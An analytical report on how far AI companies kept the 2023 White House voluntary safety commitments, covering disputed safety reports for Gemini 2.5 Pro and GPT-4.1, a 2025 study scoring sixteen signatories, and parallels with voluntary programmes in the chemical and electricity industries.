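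At a Senate hearing that September, David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, called the commitments "positive steps" but not enough. To illustrate the effect of competition, he said that Facebook voluntarily cut back on viral videos in 2018, lost that audience to TikTok, and later had to win it back with very similar videos. If AI works the same way, a company that delays a launch to finish testing loses customers to one that does not, so both have an incentive to hurry.

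### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free, but did not publish a safety report with it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 9 April 2025) described this as an apparent violation of commitment 6 and of similar promises Google had made internationally.

This model was more clearly in scope than the model in any other disputed case. Nolan and Kahn thought it "almost certainly" was, and they are supported by Google's marketing, which said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". If that is true, the model was more powerful than GPT-4 and than anything else on the market, so the July scope clause covers it on either reading of "current".

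Google gave several answers over the following weeks:

- On 2 April, it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because this was an "experimental" release, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development.
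- In mid-April, three weeks after the release, it published a six-page model card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would follow when the final version came out.

The "experimental" label is a weak defence because Commitment 6 applies to significant public releases and has no exception for previews. Such an exception would let a company offer its best model to millions of people for months without reporting on it, just by calling it unfinished. Kahn and Nolan noted that Google was also making the model widely available to American college students.

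Google's better defence is that the commitment sets no deadline, so a company that publishes three weeks late still meets it, even if the White House seems to have wanted earlier publication.

Kevin Bankston, who advised the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, also criticized the report's contents, calling its six pages "meager". They lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming to see whether the model would help with biological weapons. He suspected that Google had not finished its testing, but said it might instead be withholding the results until the full launch. Google had already said that it tested the model before release, and outsiders could not tell which account was right. Google does not seem to have relied on commitment 6's exception for findings that would be dangerous to publish.

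Bankston also saw a longer-term problem in Google's stated plan to publish its fuller safety report once for each "model family". Versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, for instance, might then get no evaluation results of their own, even though adapting a model can change its behaviour considerably.

It took longer to learn who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card without naming any, according to background notes that PauseAI prepared for an open letter. Google appears to have published the longer report in late June.

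Sixty British lawmakers signed that letter in August. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that they accused the company of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute (the former AI Safety Institute) and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google took five months to confirm this testing, and its reply did not make clear whether the institute had finished before the March release. The lawmakers had good reason to rely on the Seoul promises, which require companies to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks. The White House text does not require a company to identify its testers.

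### GPT-4.1 and the missing report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI reasoned that its newer models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did better on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a report.

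Whether OpenAI broke its commitment by releasing GPT-4.1 without a report depends on whether the scope clause's threshold was fixed or rose as stronger models came out. A fixed threshold required a report, because GPT-4.1 was stronger than GPT-4. No report was required if the threshold rose, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already been out for three weeks. OpenAI's explanation fits a rising threshold, though the company did not mention the commitments.

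| Model | First public release | Safety report | In scope if the threshold stayed at GPT-4 | In scope if the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Yes | Probably |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six pages in mid-April, longer report in late June | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Yes | No |

The fixed threshold is the better reading, and under it GPT-4.1 is the clearest breach of the three, because the other two reports eventually appeared. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro drew far more criticism. Critics were probably responding to how powerful each model was for its time. That is a reasonable way to think about danger, but it differs from what the companies had signed.

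Other reports from those months were late or lacked detail. OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks after launching it. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bankston found such failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to write these reports. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the pressure to be first, and Harris had given the Senate a similar warning.

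### The September signatories

Journalists investigated the September signatories much less. The best-documented case comes from Stability AI itself, which told the Brennan Center that it had "established an internal red teaming program in June 2024", nine months after it signed.

During those nine months, Stability AI released models that the September text probably covered. In February 2024, it announced Stable Diffusion 3 as its most capable image generator, and in April it opened the model to developers. The September text covers any model more powerful than the company's previous best, which Stable Diffusion 3 was by Stability AI's own description. The company may still have tested the model without a formal programme, and it told the Brennan Center that it regularly used outside vendors for red-teaming. But it did not say when the vendors had started, who they were or which models they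 had tested.

Stability AI hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024, six months after promising to protect unreleased model weights. It made more progress on marking AI-generated content, attaching a digitally sealed label with the model's name and version to images and video that customers made through its online service. It did not claim that images made with downloaded copies of its models also carried the labels.

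Palantir questioned how far the commitments applied to it, telling the Brennan Center that its business was not focused on foundation models, "which the majority of these commitments were structured to address". On red-teaming, it sent a guide to testing software built on language models, which used the example of a tool that summarises patients' records when nurses change shifts. The guide recommends using outside experts for red-teaming, but Palantir did not say that any had tested its own products. For commitment 4, it cited a bug bounty programme it had started in 2019.

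## The 2025 scoring of sixteen companies

Journalists had examined a handful of releases, most of them from OpenAI and Google. In August 2025 Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published scores for all sixteen signatories on all eight commitments. On average, the companies passed 53% of the study's tests. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The scores measure what each company had documented in public, so a company could score low because it did little or because it published little.

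### How the study worked

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own tests. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the White House text. Commitment 7, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

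All 30 indicators count equally, so commitments with more indicators have more weight in a company's score. Public reporting has seven indicators, watermarking has four, red-teaming has three, and bounties have two. Red-teaming, the first commitment on the White House's list, makes up a tenth of the score.

The researchers accepted only material that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the Washington Post's story about the hurried tests of GPT-4o could not affect OpenAI's score. They first gathered each company's main documents by hand. Then they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model,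 they judged the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four researchers discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% agreement substantial, which is a little generous. The companies received about half of all possible marks, so two people awarding marks at random at that rate would agree about half the time, and 75.6% is roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement. There were about seven disputed scores per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between companies mean little.

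Microsoft's marks for red-teaming show how the scoring worked:

- **Internal red-teaming: yes.** Microsoft has an AI Red Team that looks for safety and security flaws in its latest generative models.
- **External red-teaming: no.** Microsoft reported that it was building up capacity for outside testing, but did not make clear whether outside experts had tested its own models.
- **Coverage of the listed risks: no.** PyRIT, Microsoft's framework for red-teaming, dealt with many kinds of risk but left out model autonomy and self-replication.

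Microsoft earned one of three possible points for the commitment, a score of 33%, and Amazon's results were the same on all three. The researchers recorded no evidence that outsiders had tested Amazon's models, although their notes on its adversarial testing mention external red-teaming. Both companies had told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that outsiders tested their models, so a "no" from the researchers meant only that they had not found adequate documents.

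### The scores

| Company | Signed | Indicators met (of 30) | Score | Red-teaming (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% | 3 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% | 3 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% | 2 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% | 1 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 2 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% | 0 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 2 |
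| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% | 0 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% | 1 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% | 1 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 1 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% | 0 |

A few of these figures are inconsistent within the paper. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues put the average for protecting model weights at 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but in the results section of the conference version they give 22.9%. The difference apparently comes from Palantir, which has 0% for this commitment in one place and 100% in another. Palantir's indicator table shows all three marks for the commitment. The scores above follow the indicator tables, so they put Palantir at 47% and Scale AI at 40%, while the paper's main text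 has both at 36.7%. Only the higher scores reproduce the paper's averages of 53.3% for all sixteen companies and 44.6% for the September signatories.

OpenAI met one more indicator than Anthropic, and that lead depends on the vaguest commitments. On the first six commitments, which cover testing, security and disclosure, Anthropic met 22 of 23 indicators and OpenAI met 20. OpenAI overtook Anthropic on the last two commitments through activities such as a project to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment and a free AI course for schoolteachers. Anthropic scored zero on commitment 8, which concerns society's greatest challenges.

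The July signatories averaged 69.0%, about 24 points more than the September signatories. Adding up the marks by commitment shows where the two groups differed:

| Commitment | Indicators | All sixteen | July signatories | September signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| 3. Model weights | 3 | 23% | 38% | 13% |
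| 4. Bounties | 2 | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| 5. Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| 7. Societal research | 4 | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 43% | 33% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. A small part of that lead comes from the scoring method, since the researchers gave members two marks for information sharing largely for being members. Inflection, the one July signatory outside the forum, scored below the September average. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, but the July and September signatories had all had at least 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July companies' businesses better.

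### Red-teaming

All of the seven July signatories except Inflection showed that their own staff tested their models. Among the eight September signatories, only Nvidia did. Four companies in each group showed that outsiders tested their models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for all the risks listed in commitment 1.

The two groups' marks for outside testing are about equal but rest on very different evidence. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their marks by taking part in the DEF CON exercise a month before they signed, though Scale AI had only built the platform for it. Google and Meta took part too, but Google had also had its systems tested by a small number of independent groups, and Meta had used external experts. OpenAI's mark rested on its Red Teaming Network, a standing group of specialists who help it assess risks.

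Several companies that described more relevant work got no mark. IBM had brought in another company to red-team its Granite models, Salesforce had run two external exercises, and Apple had included outsiders in tests of its models. Wang and colleagues decided that none of the three had published enough detail to show a structured testing regime. That is a fair reading of commitment 1, which calls for a "detailed" regime, but a three-day event at a hackers' convention isn't a detailed regime either. It is hard to see why joining one should count for more than commissioning a test of one's own model.

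The result for the eight September signatories therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as outside testing. None of them demonstrated it if the DEF CON exercise is excluded, but at least six did if any outside testing that a company describes is enough. Versions of the paper also differ on Salesforce, which receives both the internal and external marks in one version and neither in another, based on the same exercises.

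The researchers were similarly strict about internal testing. Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises and IBM had recruited volunteers from its own staff, but neither showed that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security, the three concerns in the heading of commitment 1. Scale AI red-teamed other developers' models before release as part of its business, but had not described doing the same for its own. "One in eight" is therefore the share of September signatories that documented broad internal testing. The share that did some testing was certainly higher.

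The third indicator is the most informative, because the researchers recorded which risks were missing. Google's report on its Gemini models covered weapons and societal risks but left out the effects of tool use. Meta showed no testing for tool use or self-replication, which matches Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 finding. Nvidia's description of its testing did not adequately cover weapons or cyber capabilities. The indicator was stricter for Nvidia than the September text, which let companies skip irrelevant risks.

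Commitment 6 separately called for companies to publish the results of red-teaming, and some with good marks for testing failed to do so. Google mentioned three types of external testing of Gemini without reporting the results, and Meta described its methods for Llama 3.3 but not its findings. IBM published results for Granite, although it received no marks for red-teaming.

### When silence counts as failure

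Commitment 6, the only one that required companies to publish anything, accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On the other 23 indicators, a company could keep its promise without disclosing it publicly and still score zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it was reasonable to judge the companies on public evidence, because the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider it fairer to rely on the companies' own documents, because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. They add that most companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

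This last argument is weakest for model weights, where the average was lowest. A company that explains how it watches for insider threats may help a dishonest employee avoid detection. The researchers reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic mentioned an insider risk programme in its security standard, for example, and OpenAI described the service it uses to control access to its weights. Those examples show that other companies could say more, but not that the ten companies with no marks had poor security.

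The standard for these marks was also demanding. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure to authorised staff who needed it, and Inflection restricted access to its data and code, but neither measure counted because the researchers wanted a restriction specific to model weights. Meta had only said it intended to put protections in place.

Statements that two companies made to the Brennan Center offer a rough check on what a zero means. Stability AI got a zero for internal red-teaming although its programme had started about six months before the study's cut-off, so the score seems to reflect missing documents. Inflection had said in 2023 that it commissioned outside experts to test its models, but the researchers gave it a zero because it provided no further information. Its later admission to the Center suggests that they were right not to take the statement at face value.

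The researchers also rejected some companies' accounts of their own compliance, whereas the Brennan Center took companies at their word. Meta claimed to have kept its information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting and required information sharing to involve non-public information. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme for commitment 4 but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

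### Duties that did not apply

Eight of the sixteen companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. Those marks account for most of the 92% average watermarking score. The other eight companies averaged about 84%, and Apple accounted for most of the shortfall. Apple planned to label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it did so.

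Four free marks add 13 points to a score. For Cohere they were almost a third of everything it earned.

The researchers gave Palantir default marks for weight security because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. They gave it none for red-teaming, although a company without a frontier model has no such model to red-team. Palantir's three default marks were the only marks any September signatory received for weight security, so the group's 13% score on that commitment includes no evidence that any of them protected model weights.

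Judging companies by their flagship models is also a problem for the commitment to protect unreleased weights. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.3, so the commitment could apply to that model only before its launch, yet Meta scored zero out of three.

The scope clause is a larger problem. The five commitments it limits contain 19 of the 30 indicators. Wang and colleagues quote both versions of the clause but score every company on all 19, without establishing whether its flagship model was powerful enough to be covered. If Inflection never released a model that powerful, the clause would excuse many of its missing marks. It would not excuse the low overall score, because Inflection met only three of the 11 indicators that the clause does not affect.

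These objections pull in different directions, and it is possible to check how much they matter by recalculating the group averages on different sets of indicators:

| Indicators counted | July signatories | September signatories | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 69% | 45% | 24 |
| All except those with default marks | 67% | 38% | 30 |
| Only those on public reports | 76% | 61% | 15 |
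| Only those that the scope clause does not limit | 65% | 38% | 27 |

The July signatories score higher than the September signatories in every row. The default marks made the September group look better than its documents justified, and counting only the promise that required publication cuts the gap by more than a third. The July group's lead is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on which tests seem fair.

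### Where the tests differ from the promises

Some marks depend on how the researchers divided up the text. A company could keep commitment 4 by either creating a bounty scheme or widening an existing one, but the study scored these as separate indicators and required both for full marks. Google lost a mark because it had extended an existing programme instead of creating one, and Inflection lost a mark because it had created its first programme and had no existing one to extend.

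The text of commitment 4 requires only one of the two options. By that standard, eight companies kept it (all seven July signatories and Adobe), and the average rises from 34% to 50%. The difference between the groups is then larger than on any other commitment.

Elsewhere, the study's criteria went beyond what the companies had promised. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety evaluations of their flagship models. None got the mark for it, because the evaluations did not include results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which commitment 6 sometimes allows companies to withhold. Some of these companies had quite likely run no such tests, but the missing results do not prove this.

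The standard also varied between companies. OpenAI lost the mark for reporting limitations because its o1 report, which discusses a number of safety challenges, did not describe the model's limits comprehensively. Cohere earned that mark by listing the languages its model supports. A reader comparing only these marks would conclude that Cohere had been more open about its model's weaknesses.

The marks for information sharing mainly show that channels existed. All sixteen companies got a mark for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies and other organisations convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers gave no further marks for membership because they had no evidence that members shared sensitive information there. They did credit members of the Frontier Model Forum with sharing information with one another, although, according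 to OpenAI, the forum's confidential channel for warnings was still unfinished around that time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

For the vaguest promises, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers doubted whether commitments this broad mean anything. They were stricter about the promise to help citizens understand AI, for which no company got the mark. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities,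 while the White House text also lists AI's nature, limitations and impact.

### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, each addressing a difficulty they had in scoring these. Governments should word commitments precisely, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. For instance, if the White House had specified how much outside red-teaming it wanted, the researchers would not have had to decide whether a weekend at DEF CON was enough. Governments could put the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

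Their second recommendation is to fit commitments to a company's role, so that Palantir, for example, is not scored on protecting model weights it may not have. The White House had already moved in this direction in September 2024, when it announced separate voluntary commitments against sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

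The third is to let the public verify what companies have done. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, each company publish a report on its actions on every commitment. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, but note that such a page does not prove that Anthropic meets any particular standard.

These proposals would have made the commitments much easier to score, but they have drawbacks that the researchers mostly don't discuss. Companies have to agree to a voluntary text, and a precise one gives them more to object to. Many companies lost marks for saying nothing, which a required report after six months would address, but the report would still be a company's account of itself. Somebody else would have to check whether it was true, and the researchers don't propose who.

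Wang and colleagues hoped such reports would also show whether companies had changed their behaviour because of their promises. Their own scores can't show this, because the researchers gave credit for a practice whether it began before or after a company signed. For example, two of Meta's marks, for using AI against climate change and for training students, are based on announcements from 2022.

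## Whether signing changed what companies did

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. OpenAI began bringing in outside experts to test GPT-4 almost a year before it signed the commitments, and it continued to use outside testers afterwards. Its record on external red-teaming is good, but it might have been just as good without the commitments. The 2025 scores measure how closely each company's published practices matched its promises. There is much less evidence on whether the promises caused those practices.

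### What a causal claim would need

To show that signing changed a company's behaviour, a researcher would need to know what the company did beforehand and how similar companies that never signed behaved over the same period. The researcher would also have to rule out other pressures.

A high score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did. Suppose, using invented figures, that signatories met 40% of the study's indicators in mid-2023 and 60% at the end of 2024, while comparable companies that never signed went from 20% to 35%. The signatories finished 25 points ahead, but they started 20 points ahead, so signing could account for only five points. Even those five would be doubtful if, say, a new European law had affected the signatories more than the others.

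For the real companies, only one of those four numbers exists, the signatories' average of 53% at the end of 2024. Nobody seems to have scored the sixteen as they stood in July 2023, or applied the same indicators to non-signatories such as xAI and Mistral. Someone still could, because Wang and colleagues released their search scripts and sources. The 2023 scores would be harder to reconstruct, since companies often take down old documents.

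Other pressures are difficult to rule out as causes of what the companies did. Nine of the sixteen also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and the European Union adopted its AI Act that year. Models were also becoming more capable, which gave companies their own reasons to test them.

Stability AI comes closest to showing a visible change after signing. It set up its internal red-teaming programme nine months later, in June 2024. It had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they don't explain the programme. But it also took on new investors and a new chief executive that June, so it is hard to be confident that the White House commitments led to the change.

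### Why the July signatories scored higher

Both groups signed, so the July signatories' 24-point lead over the September signatories can't be used to measure the effect of signing. At most, it could reflect the effect of signing seven weeks earlier, which is unlikely to have mattered much by the end of 2024.

Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, while the other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. The kind of company therefore seems to matter more than when it signed.

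That conclusion depends heavily on one unusual company, Inflection. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and the upheaval may have lowered Inflection's score. However, Inflection was disclosing little even before that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inflection scored well below average in the index's October 2023 edition, which rated ten developers on how much they revealed about their models.

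The forum may have raised its members' scores. It published technical reports meant partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and members earned marks for information sharing largely by belonging. But leaving out all four information-sharing indicators only narrows the gap between members and the other ten companies from 34 points to 32. Amazon and Meta joined only seven months before the study's cut-off date, yet both outscored every non-member. Membership seems to be more a sign of what kind of company a signatory was than a cause of its score.

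Company size doesn't explain the pattern. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while Anthropic, with a small fraction of Apple's staff, came second. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, also large, scored between 50% and 53%.

Closeness to the frontier explains the ranking better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made many of the most capable models of 2024 and took the top three places. Companies with such models have more dangerous abilities to test for, and governments and reporters watch them more closely. Microsoft fits this pattern less well, since it came fourth while relying heavily on OpenAI's models.

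The text also suited the July signatories better, as Wang and colleagues suspected. The White House had asked companies to run tests that OpenAI was already running and to protect model weights, which some September signatories may not have had. But poor fit can't excuse the September signatories for earning far fewer marks than the July ones for bug bounties. Any software company can pay outsiders to report flaws in its AI products, and Palantir and Salesforce already ran bounty programmes. Closeness to the frontier is probably the best single explanation for the gap between the two groups, though it is hard to separate from fit, because the White House wrote the July text with frontier models in mind.

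### Signatories and companies that never signed

Two sets of independent ratings cover both signatories and non-signatories. Neither measures whether a company kept the White House commitments.

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave each of thirteen companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information it disclosed. Of these, 34 concern how a model is made, including its largest data sources and the water used in training, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Only about a dozen resemble anything in the White House commitments, such as naming outside evaluators or running a bug bounty for AI, so a company could miss most of the points without breaking any of its commitments.

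The AI Safety Index judges safety practices more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, runs it with a panel of experts who grade companies in six areas. Two of these, safety frameworks and existential safety, go well beyond the commitments. The institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

| Company | Signed with the White House | Transparency Index, December 2025 (of 100) | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
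|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Anthropic | Yes | Middle group | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Middle group | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google | Yes | Middle group | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Amazon | Yes | Middle group | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | Yes | Middle group | 1.10 | 4th of 9 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 66 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Writer | No | Top group | Not rated | Not rated |
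| DeepSeek | No | Middle group | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | No | Middle group | 0.98 | 5th or 6th |
| Z.ai | No | Not rated | 1.12 | 5th or 6th |
| Mistral | No | Bottom group | Not rated | 0.33 |
| xAI | No | 14 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Midjourney | No | 14 | Not rated | Not rated |

On transparency, the group averages that Wan and colleagues report imply about 48 points for the six signatories and 35 for the seven non-signatories. Most of that difference comes from IBM, without which the signatories average about 38. Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell AI to businesses, scored far higher than OpenAI or Google, though neither had signed the commitments. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were consistently more open, which seems to explain IBM's result better than its signature does. IBM earned no marks for red-teaming in the 2025 scoring study, so a high transparency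 score doesn't mean a company also scores well on testing its models.

Changes in scores over time don't favour the signatories either. OpenAI lost 14 points between 2024 and 2025 and Meta lost 29, although Mistral, which didn't sign, lost 37. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter standards for several indicators, which explains some of the drop, but companies also stopped disclosing some things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, another non-signatory, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

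The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the four signatories it rated an average score of 2.04, compared with 1.07 for the four non-signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for that lead. Meta, the fourth signatory, scored below two non-signatories, xAI and Z.ai.

By July, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. All four signatories now ranked above all five non-signatories. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and their scores are listed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. A signature from 2023 can hardly explain why Meta rose and xAI fell in the first half of 2026, so something else must affect these rankings considerably.

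The grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. A high rank also doesn't mean that a company kept its promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges about pausing development. Those pledges were separate from the White House commitments, which do not mention a pause.

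The companies that did not sign the White House commitments make a poor control group. Three of them, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed comparable commitments in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, yet in December 2025 they scored almost as well as xAI and Z.ai. Mistral finished last in July 2026 despite having signed in Seoul. Within this small group, signing a voluntary pledge doesn't seem to be associated with better grades. DeepSeek and Alibaba also answer to Chinese regulators and customers, so their scores are weak evidence of how an American company would have behaved if it had not signed.

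Only six of the sixteen signatories appear in either index, and of those six, only IBM signed in September. The ratings therefore provide almost no evidence about whether signing changed companies such as Adobe, Cohere or Palantir.

### What happened in chemicals and electricity

Economists and management researchers have studied older voluntary programmes using far better data. One is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical industry association created in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and a decade of falling public trust. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

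King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. Then they tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other firms.

Non-members improved at least as fast as members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the programme might have looked successful to anyone who examined only members. In some of the calculations members improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members.

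Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied a programme in which electric utilities promised the US Department of Energy that they would reduce greenhouse gases. Their sample had 62 early joiners (which signed at an official ceremony in March 1995), 21 late joiners and 49 utilities that stayed out. They estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then tested whether those likelihoods predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

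Participants as a whole did not cut emissions significantly more than non-participants, but early joiners did. The reported reductions are 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. These are probably yearly averages, because the same passage shows an average early joiner falling from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a 70% drop, or about 14% a year over the five years of data. A 70% cut in five years is hard to believe for a typical power company, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

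Like the AI commitments, the other two arrangements lacked penalties and relied on companies' own accounts. The utilities that joined early were more visible, faced more political pressure and had already spent more on pollution controls. Similarly, the July signatories were under closer scrutiny, and some already tested their models. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless firms look careful to outsiders. The White House list could easily have had that effect for companies that published little about their testing.

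But the September signatories don't really fit Delmas and Montes-Sancho's definition of "late joiners". Late utilities signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, some more than three and a half years after the ceremony, when the programme may have been drawing less scrutiny. The September companies signed after seven weeks, almost certainly at the White House's invitation. Apple, which waited a year, is a closer match. It scored worst, but it also had the least time to publish anything.

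The two sets of programmes probably also attracted different companies. Responsible Care drew heavy polluters, while the White House approached companies it considered leaders, and several of the worst-rated developers of 2026 did not sign. A simple comparison would therefore tend to make the AI commitments look more effective than they were, because the signatories included companies that were likely to do well anyway.

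The largest difference is in the data. American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, starting before Responsible Care existed, so King and Lenox had a baseline and could compare members with non-members on the same measure. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would be in AI, because nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is or how well a company tested it, and what companies choose to publish is a poor substitute. With sixteen signatories and only a handful of comparable outsiders, even good data might not show whether signing changed what companies did.

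Some voluntary programmes work. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which inspected plants and could turn to a federal regulator. It twice revealed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. In 2023 the White House commitments had some threat of regulation behind them, but no third party to check compliance.

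### The case that the promises mattered

The most convincing argument that signing had an effect is that the commitments gave outsiders a standard to hold companies to. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Fortune could call it an apparent violation of a promise, which is harder to answer than a complaint that Google had become less open. The five senators who questioned OpenAI about GPT-4o could ask for documents on how it planned to meet its commitments. Wang and colleagues could turn the text of the commitments into 30 tests.

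There is some evidence that this kind of scrutiny works. When the Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new disclosures made up roughly half of their points. None of those three had signed the White House commitments, so a persistent outsider with a checklist can get companies to disclose information they never promised to release. The commitments may have helped by giving such a checklist official standing and the companies' consent. But the fall in transparency the following year suggests that these disclosures don't last unless someone keeps pressing for them.

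The commitment probably changed little in Google's case. Google had already said, about a week before Fortune's article came out, that a report was coming, so the commitment may have affected the report's timing more than whether it appeared.

The commitments may also have mattered because they gave every company the same list of risks to test for. Outsiders can check a company against that list and see what is missing, as Wang and colleagues did for Meta and Google. A company that wrote its own list could have left out the risks it had not tested for.

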